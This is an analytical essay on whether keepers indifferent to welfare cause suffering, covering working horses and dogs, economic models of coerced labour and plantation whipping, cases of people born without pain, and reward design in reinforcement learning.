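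In the Street Railway Journal, a New York manager recommended 14 miles a day for a horse that worked seven days a week. Another manager, in an interview preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, said that starting the car was the hardest part and that the horses' feet usually gave out first. The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City* cites an estimate that a city horse fell on average once every 96 miles, or about once a week at 14 miles a day.

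These horses didn't work for long. An 1877 report in Masonic Periodicals says that American companies started them at six years old or later, and that well-chosen ones worked for four years on average. The manager in the interview put the average at five. Horses at London's largest tramway company may have worked longer. *Running London's tramway* (2016) reprints an 1886 newspaper report that 57 of the company's 2,681 horses had died in six months and that the company had discarded another 111. At that rate, the average horse would have worked for about eight years.

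London's omnibus companies looked after their horses in some ways. The horses had names such as Smiler and Champagne, and TfL Corporate Archives describes the staff who washed, groomed and fed them. *The Scenery of London* adds that each horse did one journey out and back a day, that one in eleven had the day off, and that a driver could ask for a tired horse to start later. But it estimates their average life at only about five years. Many of the horses may have had tolerable days until their legs or feet failed. Their short careers show that the work wore them out, but we know less about how they felt before that.

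A company may wear out animals it has paid for because replacing them costs less than working them lightly. According to the 1886 figures, the 111 discarded horses had cost the London company about £38 each, and it sold them for about £6, a loss of £32. Suppose, with the other numbers invented, that a horse costs £25 a year to keep and lasts four years if it works hard, or eight if it does a fifth less work. Four hard-worked horses then cost £132 a year, including their loss of value. The company would need five lightly worked horses to do the same job, and they would cost £145, so it saves £13 a year by wearing the horses out. Lighter work becomes cheaper only if the company loses more than about £67 on each horse, roughly twice what this one lost.

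Nineteenth-century street railway companies had no antibiotics or growth hormones, so technological sanders like these can't explain how the companies profited while their horses fared badly. A steady supply of new horses was enough to make that possible. Rollin's 2018 paper dates the end of traditional husbandry to the Industrial Revolution, which would place street railways after it ended. This dating makes the railways consistent with his history but weakens his thesis, because the animals' protection then depended on replacements being scarce or expensive.

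Working animals in poor countries are a different case, since an owner with one horse may be unable to afford another. *Assessment of the Welfare of Working Horses*, a 2026 study in South Darfur, Sudan, found that 29 per cent of the horses were thin and more than half reacted indifferently to their surroundings. Nearly half of the owners had never consulted a vet. Horses that worked every day were more likely to be thin, have skin lesions and walk abnormally. Farhat, McLean and Mahmoud (2020), in *Welfare Assessment and Identification of the Associated Risk Factors Compromising the Welfare*, found many harness wounds on donkeys in Egyptian brick kilns, and donkeys can still carry bricks with sores under their saddles.

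Owners like these may care about their animals but have no money for a vet, or not know how to fit a harness. A keeper with more money and knowledge would avoid some of this harm for his own benefit, just as a farmer gains by not frightening his cows. Some working animals also fare better. *Welfare assessment of horses and mules used in recreational and muleteer work* (Romero, Meneses and Sanchez, 2022) covers 160 horses and 40 mules in Colombia's coffee region, and 78 per cent of the horses were friendly towards the assessors. Friendliness isn't a full measure of welfare, but it would be surprising in animals that people usually hurt. The contrast with Darfur suggests that a horse can work hard for a poor owner without being miserable, but also that its usefulness doesn't protect it from misery.

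### When the animal stops being useful

Usefulness protects an animal only while it can work and somebody needs the work. Of the herding dogs that had most recently stopped working for Arnott and colleagues' respondents, 31 per cent had died during their working lives. Owners had 21 per cent put down on retirement, rehomed 5 per cent and kept 43 per cent as companions or for breeding. In New Zealand, 59 dogs in the follow-up study died or were put down, and 22 retired. Some owners were probably sparing an old or injured dog further pain, so these deaths don't measure indifference. But *The Welfare of Pig-Hunting Dogs in Australia* explains that Australian law lets owners shoot a healthy dog they no longer want, provided they do it humanely.

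Some animals never become useful. Owners dismiss about one herding dog in five during training, and Isaksen and colleagues think some of these dogs probably die because such energetic animals are hard to rehome. *Animal welfare and society* describes how, in industrial farming, hatcheries crush male chicks and farms destroy "worthless" dairy calves.

A quick death is not suffering, so a dog that herds sheep for ten years and dies from a single well-aimed shot may have had a good life. An indifferent keeper with no further use for an animal will often choose the cheapest way to get rid of it, which may be a quick death. An animal that is still worth a little can be worse off if it is sold for more work. Gordon writes in *The Horse-World of London* (1893) that London's cab horses lasted three years and then went to pull tradesmen's carts. American street railways sold their "condemned" horses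 to dealers, who resold them to farmers and peddlers.

Some of those horses may have had an easier time on a farm. But a buyer who paid £6 for a lame horse had little to lose by overworking it. The London tramway company got about £1.80 for each carcass, so a buyer who worked such a horse to death would lose only about £4. Horses therefore had less protection as they grew old and weak and most needed rest.

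An animal can also lose its value while it is still healthy. Guide Dogs UK finds homes for retired dogs, so its dogs keep their protection when they stop working, but the street railways had no such arrangement for horses that electric motors made redundant. Montreal's street railway had a thousand horses in 1889, according to Olson's *The Urban Horse and the Shaping of Montreal, 1840–1914*, and began to electrify in 1892. Once motors replaced a horse, a company that had kept it only for its work had no reason to go on paying to feed it, even if it could pull a car as well as ever.

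## Suffering as a side effect and suffering used to coerce

Side-effect suffering serves no purpose of the keeper and results from pursuing something else. The street railways gained nothing from their horses' sore feet, and horses that did the same work without pain would have suited them just as well. A pig farmer likewise gains nothing from the pain of tail docking. Suffering is coercive when a keeper imposes or threatens it because it changes someone's behaviour. An overseer who whips a man for picking too little cotton relies on the pain to make him pick more.

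Even without malice, an indifferent keeper has a reason to hurt the beings he keeps when pain is the easiest way to coerce them into doing what he wants. This is an objection to the rival view that an indifferent keeper won't go to the trouble of making anyone miserable.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible causes of suffering on an astronomical scale into three groups, which also apply to the smaller scale of today's farms. Incidental risks arise when an efficient way of reaching a goal causes suffering that nobody is trying to cause. The people responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or, like many pig farmers, they may dislike it but not enough to pay to avoid it. Agential risks arise when someone wants to do harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Natural risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, involve no powerful agent.

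Side-effect suffering is incidental in this sense, but coercive suffering is harder to classify. The overseer hurts the man on purpose, yet he would put the whip down if the man picked as much without it. Baumann classes threats meant to force an enemy to yield as agential risks. But he classes the possibility that future learning machines might suffer from negative reward signals as an incidental risk, even though those signals would also be used to change behaviour. Whichever label we choose, an indifferent agent can still harm someone deliberately.

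### What a threat saves the keeper

In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) uses an economic model to show that threatening pain can be a rational way to get someone to work.

Suppose working hard lowers a worker's welfare by 4 points and raises her chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Her keeper can see whether she succeeds but not how hard she tries. If success leaves her D points better off than failure, working hard gains her 0.4 × D points on average, which makes up for the 4 points she loses only if D is at least 10. The keeper can create this gap by adding 10 points for success or taking away 10 for failure.

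| | Free worker | Captive |
|---|---|---|
| After success | +10 | 0 |
| After failure | 0 | −10 |
| Cost of effort | −4 | −4 |
| Worker's average | +4 | −6 |
| Average reward the keeper pays | 8 | 0 |

The captive and the free worker work equally hard because both face the same gap. The captive ends up 10 points worse off than the free worker, and the keeper saves 8. This is a net loss of 2, but an indifferent keeper counts only the 8.

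The captive works hard every time but still fails one time in five, so she suffers for bad luck. If the keeper could watch her perfectly, he could threaten to take away 4 points for idleness and never have to carry out the threat. She would suffer more if results were a weaker sign of her effort. For example, if hard work raised her chance of success only from 0.6 to 0.8, the gap would have to be 20, and her average would fall to −8.

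A worker with anywhere better to go would leave. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) build their model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* around this fact. The employer first invests in "guns", meaning anything that makes leaving worse, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or threats against the worker's family. He then offers terms just good enough to keep her. In the example, if leaving is worth 0 to her, he can offer 6 for success and −4 for failure, which costs him 4.8 on average. If he lowers the value of leaving to −6, he doesn't have to pay her at all.

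This fits Chwe's conclusion that pain falls on people with bad alternatives. He uses it to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers but not adults.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that employers who want the most effort gain the most from using force. Taking a point off the reward for success saves an employer 0.8 points on average if the worker succeeds eight times in ten, but only 0.4 if she succeeds four times in ten. More productive employers therefore use more force, and a coerced worker is worse off with them than with less productive ones. This is a reason to doubt that a more capable keeper would be gentler. He would stop frightening cows because frightened cows give less milk, but fear can be what makes a captive work.

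### When rewards are cheaper

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, punishing costs the employer nothing. In practice he has to pay guards, and a badly injured worker can't work. Even so, punishment has an advantage over reward in the example. The captive seldom fails, so she loses only 2 points to punishment on average, while the free worker usually succeeds and earns 8 in rewards. If a point of punishment costs the employer as much as a point of reward, he saves 6 points that he can spend on guards.

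Punishment loses its advantage when even hard work usually fails. Suppose that an inventor's effort still lowers his welfare by 4 points but raises his chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.2. The gap between what he gets for success and for failure must now be 40 points. A keeper who used rewards would still give 8 points on average, but one who used punishment would have to inflict an average of 32. An indifferent keeper would probably do better to use rewards.

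A keeper also has more reason to use rewards when people can leave. In *The economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) asks why some rebel groups force people to fight while others pay them. Able recruits have good alternatives and run away from a leader who coerces them, so coercion works only on the less able. If punishing costs as much as rewarding, the leader will always prefer to pay able recruits, so coercion is the better choice only where punishing costs less.

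The kind of work matters too. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly needs effort, such as carrying ore, from work that mainly needs care, such as tending vines. An earlier version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's paper (2009) summarizes him as claiming that coercion can motivate effort but not care. Fenoaltea cites research in which anger, like other strong arousal, helps people with physical tasks but not mental ones, and quotes an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

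A frightened or resentful worker can also do damage. Fenoaltea calculates that an enslaved worker in the American South could ruin about $200 worth of property through carelessness or malice, which was a quarter of an average slave's price. A slave in a Roman vineyard tended about three acres, and the improvements on that land had cost about five times his price, so his owner had much more to lose from spiteful pruning.

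Mining fits the pattern. Fenoaltea notes that unfree workers in the silver mines of Potosí, in the Andes, carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it were free. In the Colombian Chocó, where separating precious metal from gravel required care more than strength, enslaved miners often gained their freedom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason for the pattern. If becoming more productive leads an employer to use more force, workers have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to him.

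### Whipping in the American South

*Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, is the best-known argument that planters relied on rewards. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they argued that owners couldn't beat the right attitude into enslaved people and had to encourage it with prizes, holidays, bonuses and promotions. They also thought that owners held back out of self-interest, because brutality could damage their most valuable property.

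Fogel and Engerman based part of their evidence on a count of whippings in the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter. The diary records 160 in 1840 and 1841, which they reported as 0.7 a year for each field hand. According to a summary by San José State University, the historian Herbert Gutman objected that they had divided by too many people. They had used an inventory of the 200 people Barrow owned when he died in 1854, but the 1840 census counted only 129. The corrected figure is about 1.03 whippings a year. Gutman thought it more significant that Barrow had someone whipped every four or five days.

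Macmillan's *How Often Were Slaves Whipped?*, a textbook account of the same diary, reports that 60 of Barrow's 77 field hands were whipped at least once in 23 months. Most of the other 17 were children or pregnant women. On Barrow's plantation, as on many others, whippings were public, and the other enslaved people had to watch.

The number of whippings can't measure how much enslaved people suffered from the threat of them. An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so everyone on a plantation with few whippings might still have been terrified. The economist Eric Hilt makes this point in The Economic Historian's *Slavery, Power, and Cliometrics* (2020), and adds that the risk of rape may have driven young women into unwanted marriages for protection. He considers Fogel and Engerman's claims about humane treatment thoroughly discredited.

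In their part of the reply to *Time on the Cross*, Gutman and the economist Richard Sutch pointed out that Fogel and Engerman had quoted the traveller Frederick Law Olmsted's description of a gang of workers hoeing as evidence of teamwork, but had left out his remark that the whip "was evidently in constant use". Sutch's later review of the debate, *The Economics of African American Slavery* (2018), describes overseers who weighed each person's cotton to decide whom to reward and whom to discipline. Planters often whipped people who picked too little. Fogel eventually accepted that high output depended on long, hard work under a constant threat of physical punishment.

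Barrow's own reasons mostly fit the economic account, since nearly 80 per cent concerned poor work, such as picking "very trashy cotton". He didn't think himself cruel, and he condemned a neighbour who had castrated three enslaved men. Fogel and Engerman themselves gave an economic reason for using the whip. Hunger and prison cost a slave owner more than they cost a northern employer, presumably because the owner lost the work of anyone he starved or locked up.

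Barrow also whipped people for impudence and family quarrels, and devised punishments to humiliate them. Slaveholders wanted deference as well as cotton, and some enjoyed their power, so not all the pain they caused is evidence of what an indifferent keeper would do.

The textbook also says that whipping failed, because nothing in the diary indicates that it changed anyone's behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we don't know how much Barrow's workers would have picked without the threat. In the worked example, the keeper goes on punishing a captive who always works as hard as she can, and an observer who saw only the punishments might think they had no effect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009) cite the economists Ransom and Sutch, who held that Southern farm output collapsed after the Civil War because black workers withdrew their labour. This suggests that force had made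 people work more than they would have chosen to.

Barrow also gave rewards. At Christmas in 1840 he handed out $700, or roughly $5 for each person he owned. Gutman replied that Barrow had no system of rewards, and the diary supports this. In 1842 Barrow wrote that times were too hard to give more than food and drink. Because the Christmas gifts depended on the price of cotton, they gave people little reason to pick faster in September.

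### Threatening captives to move someone else

A keeper can also control one person by threatening another. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include threats against workers' families among their examples of "guns". Enslaved people would have had good reason to believe an owner who threatened to sell a family member. Sutch reports that in a sample of 5,785 slave sales in New Orleans, only 40 included a husband and wife together.

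The person under threat doesn't have to do anything, or even be able to work. What matters is that someone else cares about her and has something the keeper wants. That third party has a reason to give in when

chance the keeper carries out the threat × suffering threatened × weight the third party gives it > cost of giving in.

Suppose the third party cares about the captive's suffering as much as his own and thinks there is a 50% chance that the keeper is bluffing. The keeper can then get any concession that harms the third party by less than 50 points by threatening to inflict 100 points of suffering on the captive. To get a concession that harms him by 500 points, the keeper has to threaten more than 1,000, which could mean worse pain or more captives.

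In the cases so far, other people's concern has mostly protected captives. Norwegian law protects piglets, and relatives' visits protect nursing-home residents, because people who care have some power over the keeper. If the keeper has power over those people instead, he still gives the captive's welfare no weight, but their concern gives him a reason to hurt her, since he can use her suffering to coerce them.

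An indifferent keeper gains nothing by threatening to hurt a captive if the people he wants to coerce will never give in. If they give in at once, he has no need to hurt her. If they refuse, hurting her gains him nothing unless it makes his later threats more believable. He might also fake her suffering if that were easier and they couldn't check. He is most likely to hurt her when they waver, can see what happens to her, and will face more demands later.

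### Which kind would last

Suffering that is a side effect falls as relief gets cheaper, since even an indifferent farmer will use an anaesthetic that pays for itself. An overseer who whips people to make them work would not want them to have a painkiller, however cheap, because it would weaken the threat. For the same reason, he needs them to remain able to suffer, whereas a pig farmer would be no worse off if his pigs could not suffer but grew just as well.

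A keeper who uses suffering to coerce can also make it as intense as his purpose requires. If hard work made the captive 8 points worse off instead of 4, he would double the punishment. With workers, he has to stop short of injuries that lose him more labour than the threat gains. A captive he holds only to put pressure on someone else doesn't have to be fit for work, so the main limit is how much she can feel and survive. By contrast, docking causes only as much pain as the cheapest method of removing a tail involves.

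On farms, though, suffering as a side effect is a much larger problem than suffering used to coerce. A handler who slaps a cow to make her walk is coercing her, but threats can't make a hen lay or a piglet grow, because neither is something the animal can choose to do.

Even where threats work, a keeper may find a cheaper way to get the job done. He could change the worker so that she wants to do it, as breeders have done with sheepdogs, which are keen enough to work without threats. He could also replace her with a machine, as street railways replaced their horses with electric motors. An indifferent keeper would do either as soon as it cost less than guards, food and lost work, and would then have no reason to force anyone to work.

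A keeper who holds a woman captive to control her father can't replace her with a machine unless her father cares about the machine or mistakes it for her. Making her unable to suffer wouldn't help the keeper either, because threatening to hurt her would then lose much of its force. Keepers could therefore continue to hold captives for this purpose long after they had stopped needing anyone's labour.

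## Whether a working body and mind need suffering

An overseer with a whip relies on his workers' ability to suffer, but a farmer who wants eggs seems to need that ability in his hens only if they would soon injure themselves and die without it. The argument about keepers assumes that they leave this ability in place, so it matters whether they could do without it. Most of the evidence comes from people who feel little or no pain.

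### Noticing damage, minding it and acting on it

When someone touches a hot stove, her nerves detect the damage, she feels something unpleasant, and she pulls her hand away. These usually happen together, but one can happen without the others. In *Evolution of Pain*, McGinn points out that the knee-jerk and blink reflexes move the body quickly without any pain, and asks why a crushed toe has to hurt.

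Surgeons have sometimes treated severe chronic pain with a lobotomy, which disconnects part of the front of the brain. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) reports that these patients said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. They still flinched from harmful things, often more than other people do. Morphine can have a similar effect. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (Gwern) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people given morphine after a pain has started often report that the pain continues but they don't mind it.

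Gwern also describes the opposite case, a German man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that register touch. When researchers heated a spot on his arm, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the arm, but denied that it was burning or even slightly painful.

A body can detect damage and withdraw from it by reflex with little distress. But a reflex lasts only a moment, and a broken leg needs weeks of rest. People who feel no pain have little to make them rest the leg.

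### People born without pain

A nerve cell fires when sodium flows into it through channels in its membrane. The gene SCN9A carries the instructions for the main part of one such channel, Nav1.7, which is especially common in the nerves that detect damage. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) traced a complete lack of pain to this gene.

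One study of people who cannot feel pain began with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof. The researchers then found six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. They could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and could tell hot food from cold. Their intelligence seemed normal, and the older ones had learned when other people expect pain, so they pretended to be hurt after football tackles.

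In each family, the affected children had two copies of a mutation that cuts the channel protein short. In cells in a dish, the normal gene produced an electrical current more than 100 times the background level, while the children's versions produced no more than the background. A year later, *Loss-of-function mutations in the Nav1.7 gene underlie congenital indifference to pain* (2007) reported SCN9A mutations in affected people from nine families of seven nationalities.

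All six children had injured their lips or tongue by biting them before they were five, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections, which their families and doctors discovered only because a child limped or stopped using a limb. Other reports are similar. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three sisters who had lost toes and the tips of their tongues and had pulled out their own teeth. In the 1930s, Ford and Wilkins described a boy who kept running around for months after a rock broke a bone in his foot.

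The condition also damages joints, though this can take longer to show. The six children's joints looked normal, but Xie, Tang and colleagues link the condition to a disease that destroys bones and joints (*Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient*, 2021). People normally shift their weight all day without thinking about it, which protects their skin and joints from pressure (Nesse and Schulkin, *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, 2019). Someone who never feels uncomfortable has no urge to move, so she can damage her body by sitting still.

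Nesse and Schulkin say that people born without pain end up with deformities and die early, but Cox and colleagues heard of no increase in early deaths in the three families they studied. Doctors are also more likely to write about patients with terrible injuries than about those who have learned to be careful. Still, even the children in those three families had serious injuries, which is good evidence that pain normally prevents a lot of harm.

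These children can still suffer in other ways. Gerrans cites studies in which people born unable to feel pain felt distress when they saw pictures of injuries. Nothing in the reports suggests that the children can't be lonely, frightened or bored. So although their condition is evidence of what happens to a body without pain, it isn't evidence about whether a mind needs suffering.

### Brand's warning system

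If pain matters only because it carries information about damage, some other signal ought to work as well. The surgeon Paul Brand, who treated people with leprosy in India, concluded that most of their ulcers and lost fingers came from injuries they didn't notice because the disease had deadened their nerves. Gwern quotes Brand's account of a patient who tucked his crutches under his arm and ran on a dislocated ankle to get near the front of a queue. His leg bone broke through the skin, and Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee.

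Brand later spent years trying to build an artificial replacement for pain, an attempt Gwern summarizes from Brand's book. The team made gloves and socks with sensors that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the damage would come later. The team then added electric shocks, but patients switched the system off when they wanted to do something dangerous and switched it on again afterward.

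The patients who ignored the warnings had the information but didn't act on it, which suggests that a signal has to matter to the person at the time as well as be accurate. The shocks did matter to them, or they wouldn't have switched them off. The second design failed because wearers could turn off the shocks, which nobody can do with an ordinary toothache. Gwern argues that people are too short-sighted to look after their bodies by planning alone, so pain protects us because we can't dismiss it.

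The experiment doesn't show that only pain could do this. Brand's patients had ordinary human motives, and the device added a warning without changing what they wanted or taking the final decision away from them. A device that turned off the stove, instead of warning the person touching it, wouldn't have depended on the patient's cooperation.

### Jo Cameron

A Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, has come much closer than those patients to living well without pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her, without naming her, as a patient of 66 who had a hand operation that most people find very painful. She took nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly worn hip that she said had never hurt.

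She had cut and burned herself all her life, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. The wounds healed quickly. Very hot chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She is more relevant than the children with SCN9A mutations because she seems to experience little suffering of several kinds. She had married, raised two children and reached her late sixties fit and active, apart from arthritis.

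Cameron's nerves have working Nav1.7 channels, as far as anyone knows, and the cause lies elsewhere. An enzyme called FAAH breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Habib and colleagues found that her blood had 70 per cent more anandamide than other people's, and about three times as much of two related substances.

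Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the missing DNA has this effect. When they removed the same stretch from human cells, the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half. The stretch contains a switch that normally boosts FAAH, and FAAH-OUT also helps prevent chemical marks that would shut FAAH down.

Cameron has had problems that may come from the same mutations. She often forgets words in mid-sentence and loses her keys. Gwern adds that as a child she broke an arm and didn't have it treated until it had begun to set at an odd angle, and that foster children she took in stole her savings. She also sought treatment for her hip and hand very late. A person without access to surgeons might have become unable to walk.

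Cameron is also only one person, and researchers might not have studied her if she had died young. Matthew Hill, who worked on the 2019 paper, later heard from about half a dozen other people who feel little pain, and thought many of them were much less stable than her. But one case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can live a long and useful life with very little pain or anxiety, though we can't infer from it how often such a life would go well.

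### Noticing pain without minding it

People with pain asymbolia can tell that something is hurting them but don't mind. The condition usually follows brain damage. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since 1928, when Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones but never pulled her arm away when it was pricked or struck.

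In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six more patients. Gerrans reports that the patients didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and five didn't react to verbal threats either. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and this didn't worry them.

The patients with asymbolia got the information from pain without the distress, but they also lacked the motive to protect themselves, much like Brand's patients when a glove warned them. The patients with lobotomies at least kept their reflexes.

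The evidence from so few patients is limited. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that Berthier's team tested its patients soon after a stroke, and that no one had since reproduced the finding that damage to the insula, a region deep in the brain, causes asymbolia. The strokes had often damaged neighbouring regions too. It is therefore uncertain which part of the brain makes pain unpleasant, and whether the patients would eventually have learned to look after themselves.

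### Do signals need negative values?

People who can't feel pain, or who feel it but don't mind it, get injured because a burn doesn't seem worse to them than no burn. To prevent this, it might be enough for a burn to feel less good than everything else, without feeling bad.

Reinforcement learning, a method of training computer programs through numerical rewards, gives a precise version of this idea. Suppose that a robot has to walk for ever and can take either a stony path, with a reward of −5 per step, or a smooth one, with a reward of −1. It counts each later step for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A reward of *r* on every step is then worth

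*r* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*r*.

The stony path is worth −50 and the smooth one −10. If the designer adds 6 to every reward, both totals become positive:

| | Reward per step | Total value | Reward after adding 6 | New total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stony path | −5 | −50 | 1 | 10 |
| Smooth path | −1 | −10 | 5 | 50 |

Every plan gains the same 60 points, so the smooth path is still the robot's best choice, and it avoids the stones just as reliably when every number is positive. Tomasik (2014) makes the same point in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* about an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps.

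The result can fail if the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. Suppose the robot has to leave a building, and it gets a reward of −1 for each step until it is out and nothing afterwards. Leaving in one step is worth −1 and wandering forever is worth −10, so it leaves. If the designer adds 6 to the reward for each step, leaving is worth 5 and wandering is worth 50, so the robot never leaves.

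Adding the same number to every reward wouldn't produce the right behaviour, but the designer could still avoid negative values by giving nothing for each step inside and 10 points for getting out. Leaving on the first step would then be worth 10 and leaving on the second only 9, so the robot would hurry without any penalty.

This exception matters for living things because they can die early. If every step gives a reward of −1 and death gives 0, an agent that only maximizes its total reward does best to die at once. If every step gives 5 instead, the agent has a reason to stay alive. A keeper who wanted a being to look after itself might therefore prefer positive rewards.

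### Reward numbers and feelings

A programmer may not be able to abolish suffering by adding 6 to every reward. Tomasik finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on a minus sign in a program. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who imagines shifting all of a robot's rewards until they are positive. If the robot still yelled for help when injured, Schubert says, its pain would not seem to have gone away.

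An earlier version of Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering also separates learning from liking. Raising or lowering dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards, always changes how much an animal or person wants a reward but often doesn't change how much they seem to enjoy it. People also learn many habits without being aware of it. A number that trains behaviour therefore might not correspond to any feeling.

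Tomasik suggests that an experience is negative because the agent tries to escape it and to avoid it in future. A robot that found being repaired rewarding would injure itself to get repaired, so an agent has to try to get away from injury, whatever reward values its designer uses. On this view, suffering may come with any strong motive to escape, and a being that protected its body as well as we do might have to suffer as we do.

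The lobotomy patients are some evidence that a working body doesn't need suffering, because they drew back from harmful things without being troubled by them, but that was only a reflex. Nobody has found a person who never minds having a broken leg, yet rests it for six weeks purely because resting feels better than walking.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that future beings could live without suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposes replacing pleasure and pain with what he calls gradients of bliss, so that everything feels good but some things feel better. The Reducing Suffering essay illustrates this with a scale of feeling that runs from 80 to 100 instead of from −10 to 10. Both scales are 20 points wide, so they allow equally large differences in feeling. A person who touched a stove might drop from 95 to 80 and pull her hand away to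 get back to 95.

Tomasik doubts this would work as well as Pearce hopes. Suppose a rabbit gets +1 for a day of eating grass and −10,000 when a fox eats it. Shifting the scale so that no value is negative would make grass worth 10,001, an ordinary neutral experience 10,000 and being eaten 0. Evolution can more easily add one terrible feeling for a rare danger than make everything else wonderful. A brain might also struggle to tell 10,000 from 10,001, and then the rabbit wouldn't bother to eat.

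This explains why animals don't already live on gradients of bliss, but it is a weaker objection to designing a being that does. A designer can start from a high baseline, which evolution had no reason to do. The rabbit also needs such a wide range of values only because it lives among foxes. If a fence kept the foxes out, the worst thing it had to avoid might be a thorn, so a narrower range might be enough.

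Gwern raises a different problem, that plans can go wrong. A mind might enjoy running across burning sand because it expects to find water on the other side. If there is no water, it needs something to make it stop before it cripples itself. A fall in pleasure from 95 to 80 might do this if it were as hard to ignore as pain, but a person who still felt wonderful might decide to put up with 80.

None of the human cases tests Pearce's proposal. Cameron, though cheerful, isn't an example of it, because she often didn't feel her burns and so had no drop in pleasure to react to. The children with SCN9A mutations had no warning signal either, and the people with asymbolia had one that didn't change what they wanted. Their injuries show that a body needs some burns to feel worse than no burn, which Pearce accepts. We don't know whether people could stay safe if even their worst feelings were good.

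### Protecting a body from outside

Pain is close to necessary for people as they are, without special protection. Evolution has made it far more common than it needs to be, because false alarms do little harm, and this is partly why doctors can usually give painkillers safely. But Nesse and Schulkin note that people with arthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster, so even pain that seems useless may be protective.

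A keeper could do much of this work instead. Brand's more successful methods didn't depend on the patient noticing anything. A retired orthopaedic surgeon who joined him in India made shoes for people with numb feet, adjusting each pair until no part of the foot was under too much pressure. Hektoen International (2017) reports that Brand later used similar methods, with equally good results, for people with diabetes, who can also lose feeling in their feet. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that careful medical attention can lengthen the lives of people born without pain. These are doctors' judgments, not trial results, but they are consistent with the injuries, many of which a safer room or a daily examination would have prevented or caught early.

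A keeper who wanted to replace pain would have to remove hot and sharp things, turn a sleeping person to prevent pressure sores, and check for breaks and infections. Some dangers would be hard to spot from outside. "Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function" describes a woman who had appendicitis without pain, and a keeper would need to take her temperature or test her blood to detect it. The keeper would also need to stop people from undoing the protection, as Brand's patients did when they switched off their shocks. Someone who controls the building can do that more easily than a doctor whose patients go home.

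Other kinds of suffering may be easier to replace. Hunger makes an animal look for food, but a farmer who feeds his hens on time doesn't need them to look. A mink's boredom would make her explore if she were free, but in a bare cage it helps neither her nor the farmer. Curiosity is harder to give up in a being that has to learn new work, though pleasure in finding things out might motivate it as well as a dislike of monotony would.

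Pain also protects a kept animal less than a free one, because she often can't get away from what hurts her. The more of her life the keeper controls, the more her safety depends on what he does rather than on her own response to pain.

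## Whether an indifferent keeper would engineer suffering away

A sow in a crate too narrow to turn around in feels pain that is of almost no use to her or the farmer. The argument that indifferent keepers cause suffering assumes that pigs can feel this pain, but farmers might one day buy pigs that can't feel it.

### Livestock that don't mind pain

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), the philosopher Shriver proposed replacing the animals on factory farms with animals that notice injuries but don't mind them. The proposal relies on the brain processing pain along two pathways. One, through the somatosensory cortex, registers where a pain is and whether it is sharp or burning. The other, mainly through the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, makes it unpleasant. People with damage to the anterior cingulate, like the lobotomy patients, report feeling pain without minding it.

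Rats can't report what they feel, so researchers watch where they go. A rat that repeatedly gets hurt in a dark chamber starts to prefer a light one. Rats with a damaged anterior cingulate still pull their paws away from whatever hurts, but they don't develop this preference. In another experiment, researchers injected a chemical that excites the anterior cingulate, and rats began to avoid a place where nothing had hurt them.

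Shriver then turns to mice with particular genes disabled. Mice without the enzymes AC1 and AC8 reacted normally to brief heat and pressure. But when researchers injected an irritant into a paw, these mice licked the paw much less than usual over the next few hours. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a drug that partly makes up for the missing enzymes restored the licking. Mice without the molecule P311 also reacted normally to heat and pressure, but didn't learn to avoid the place where the irritant had hurt them.

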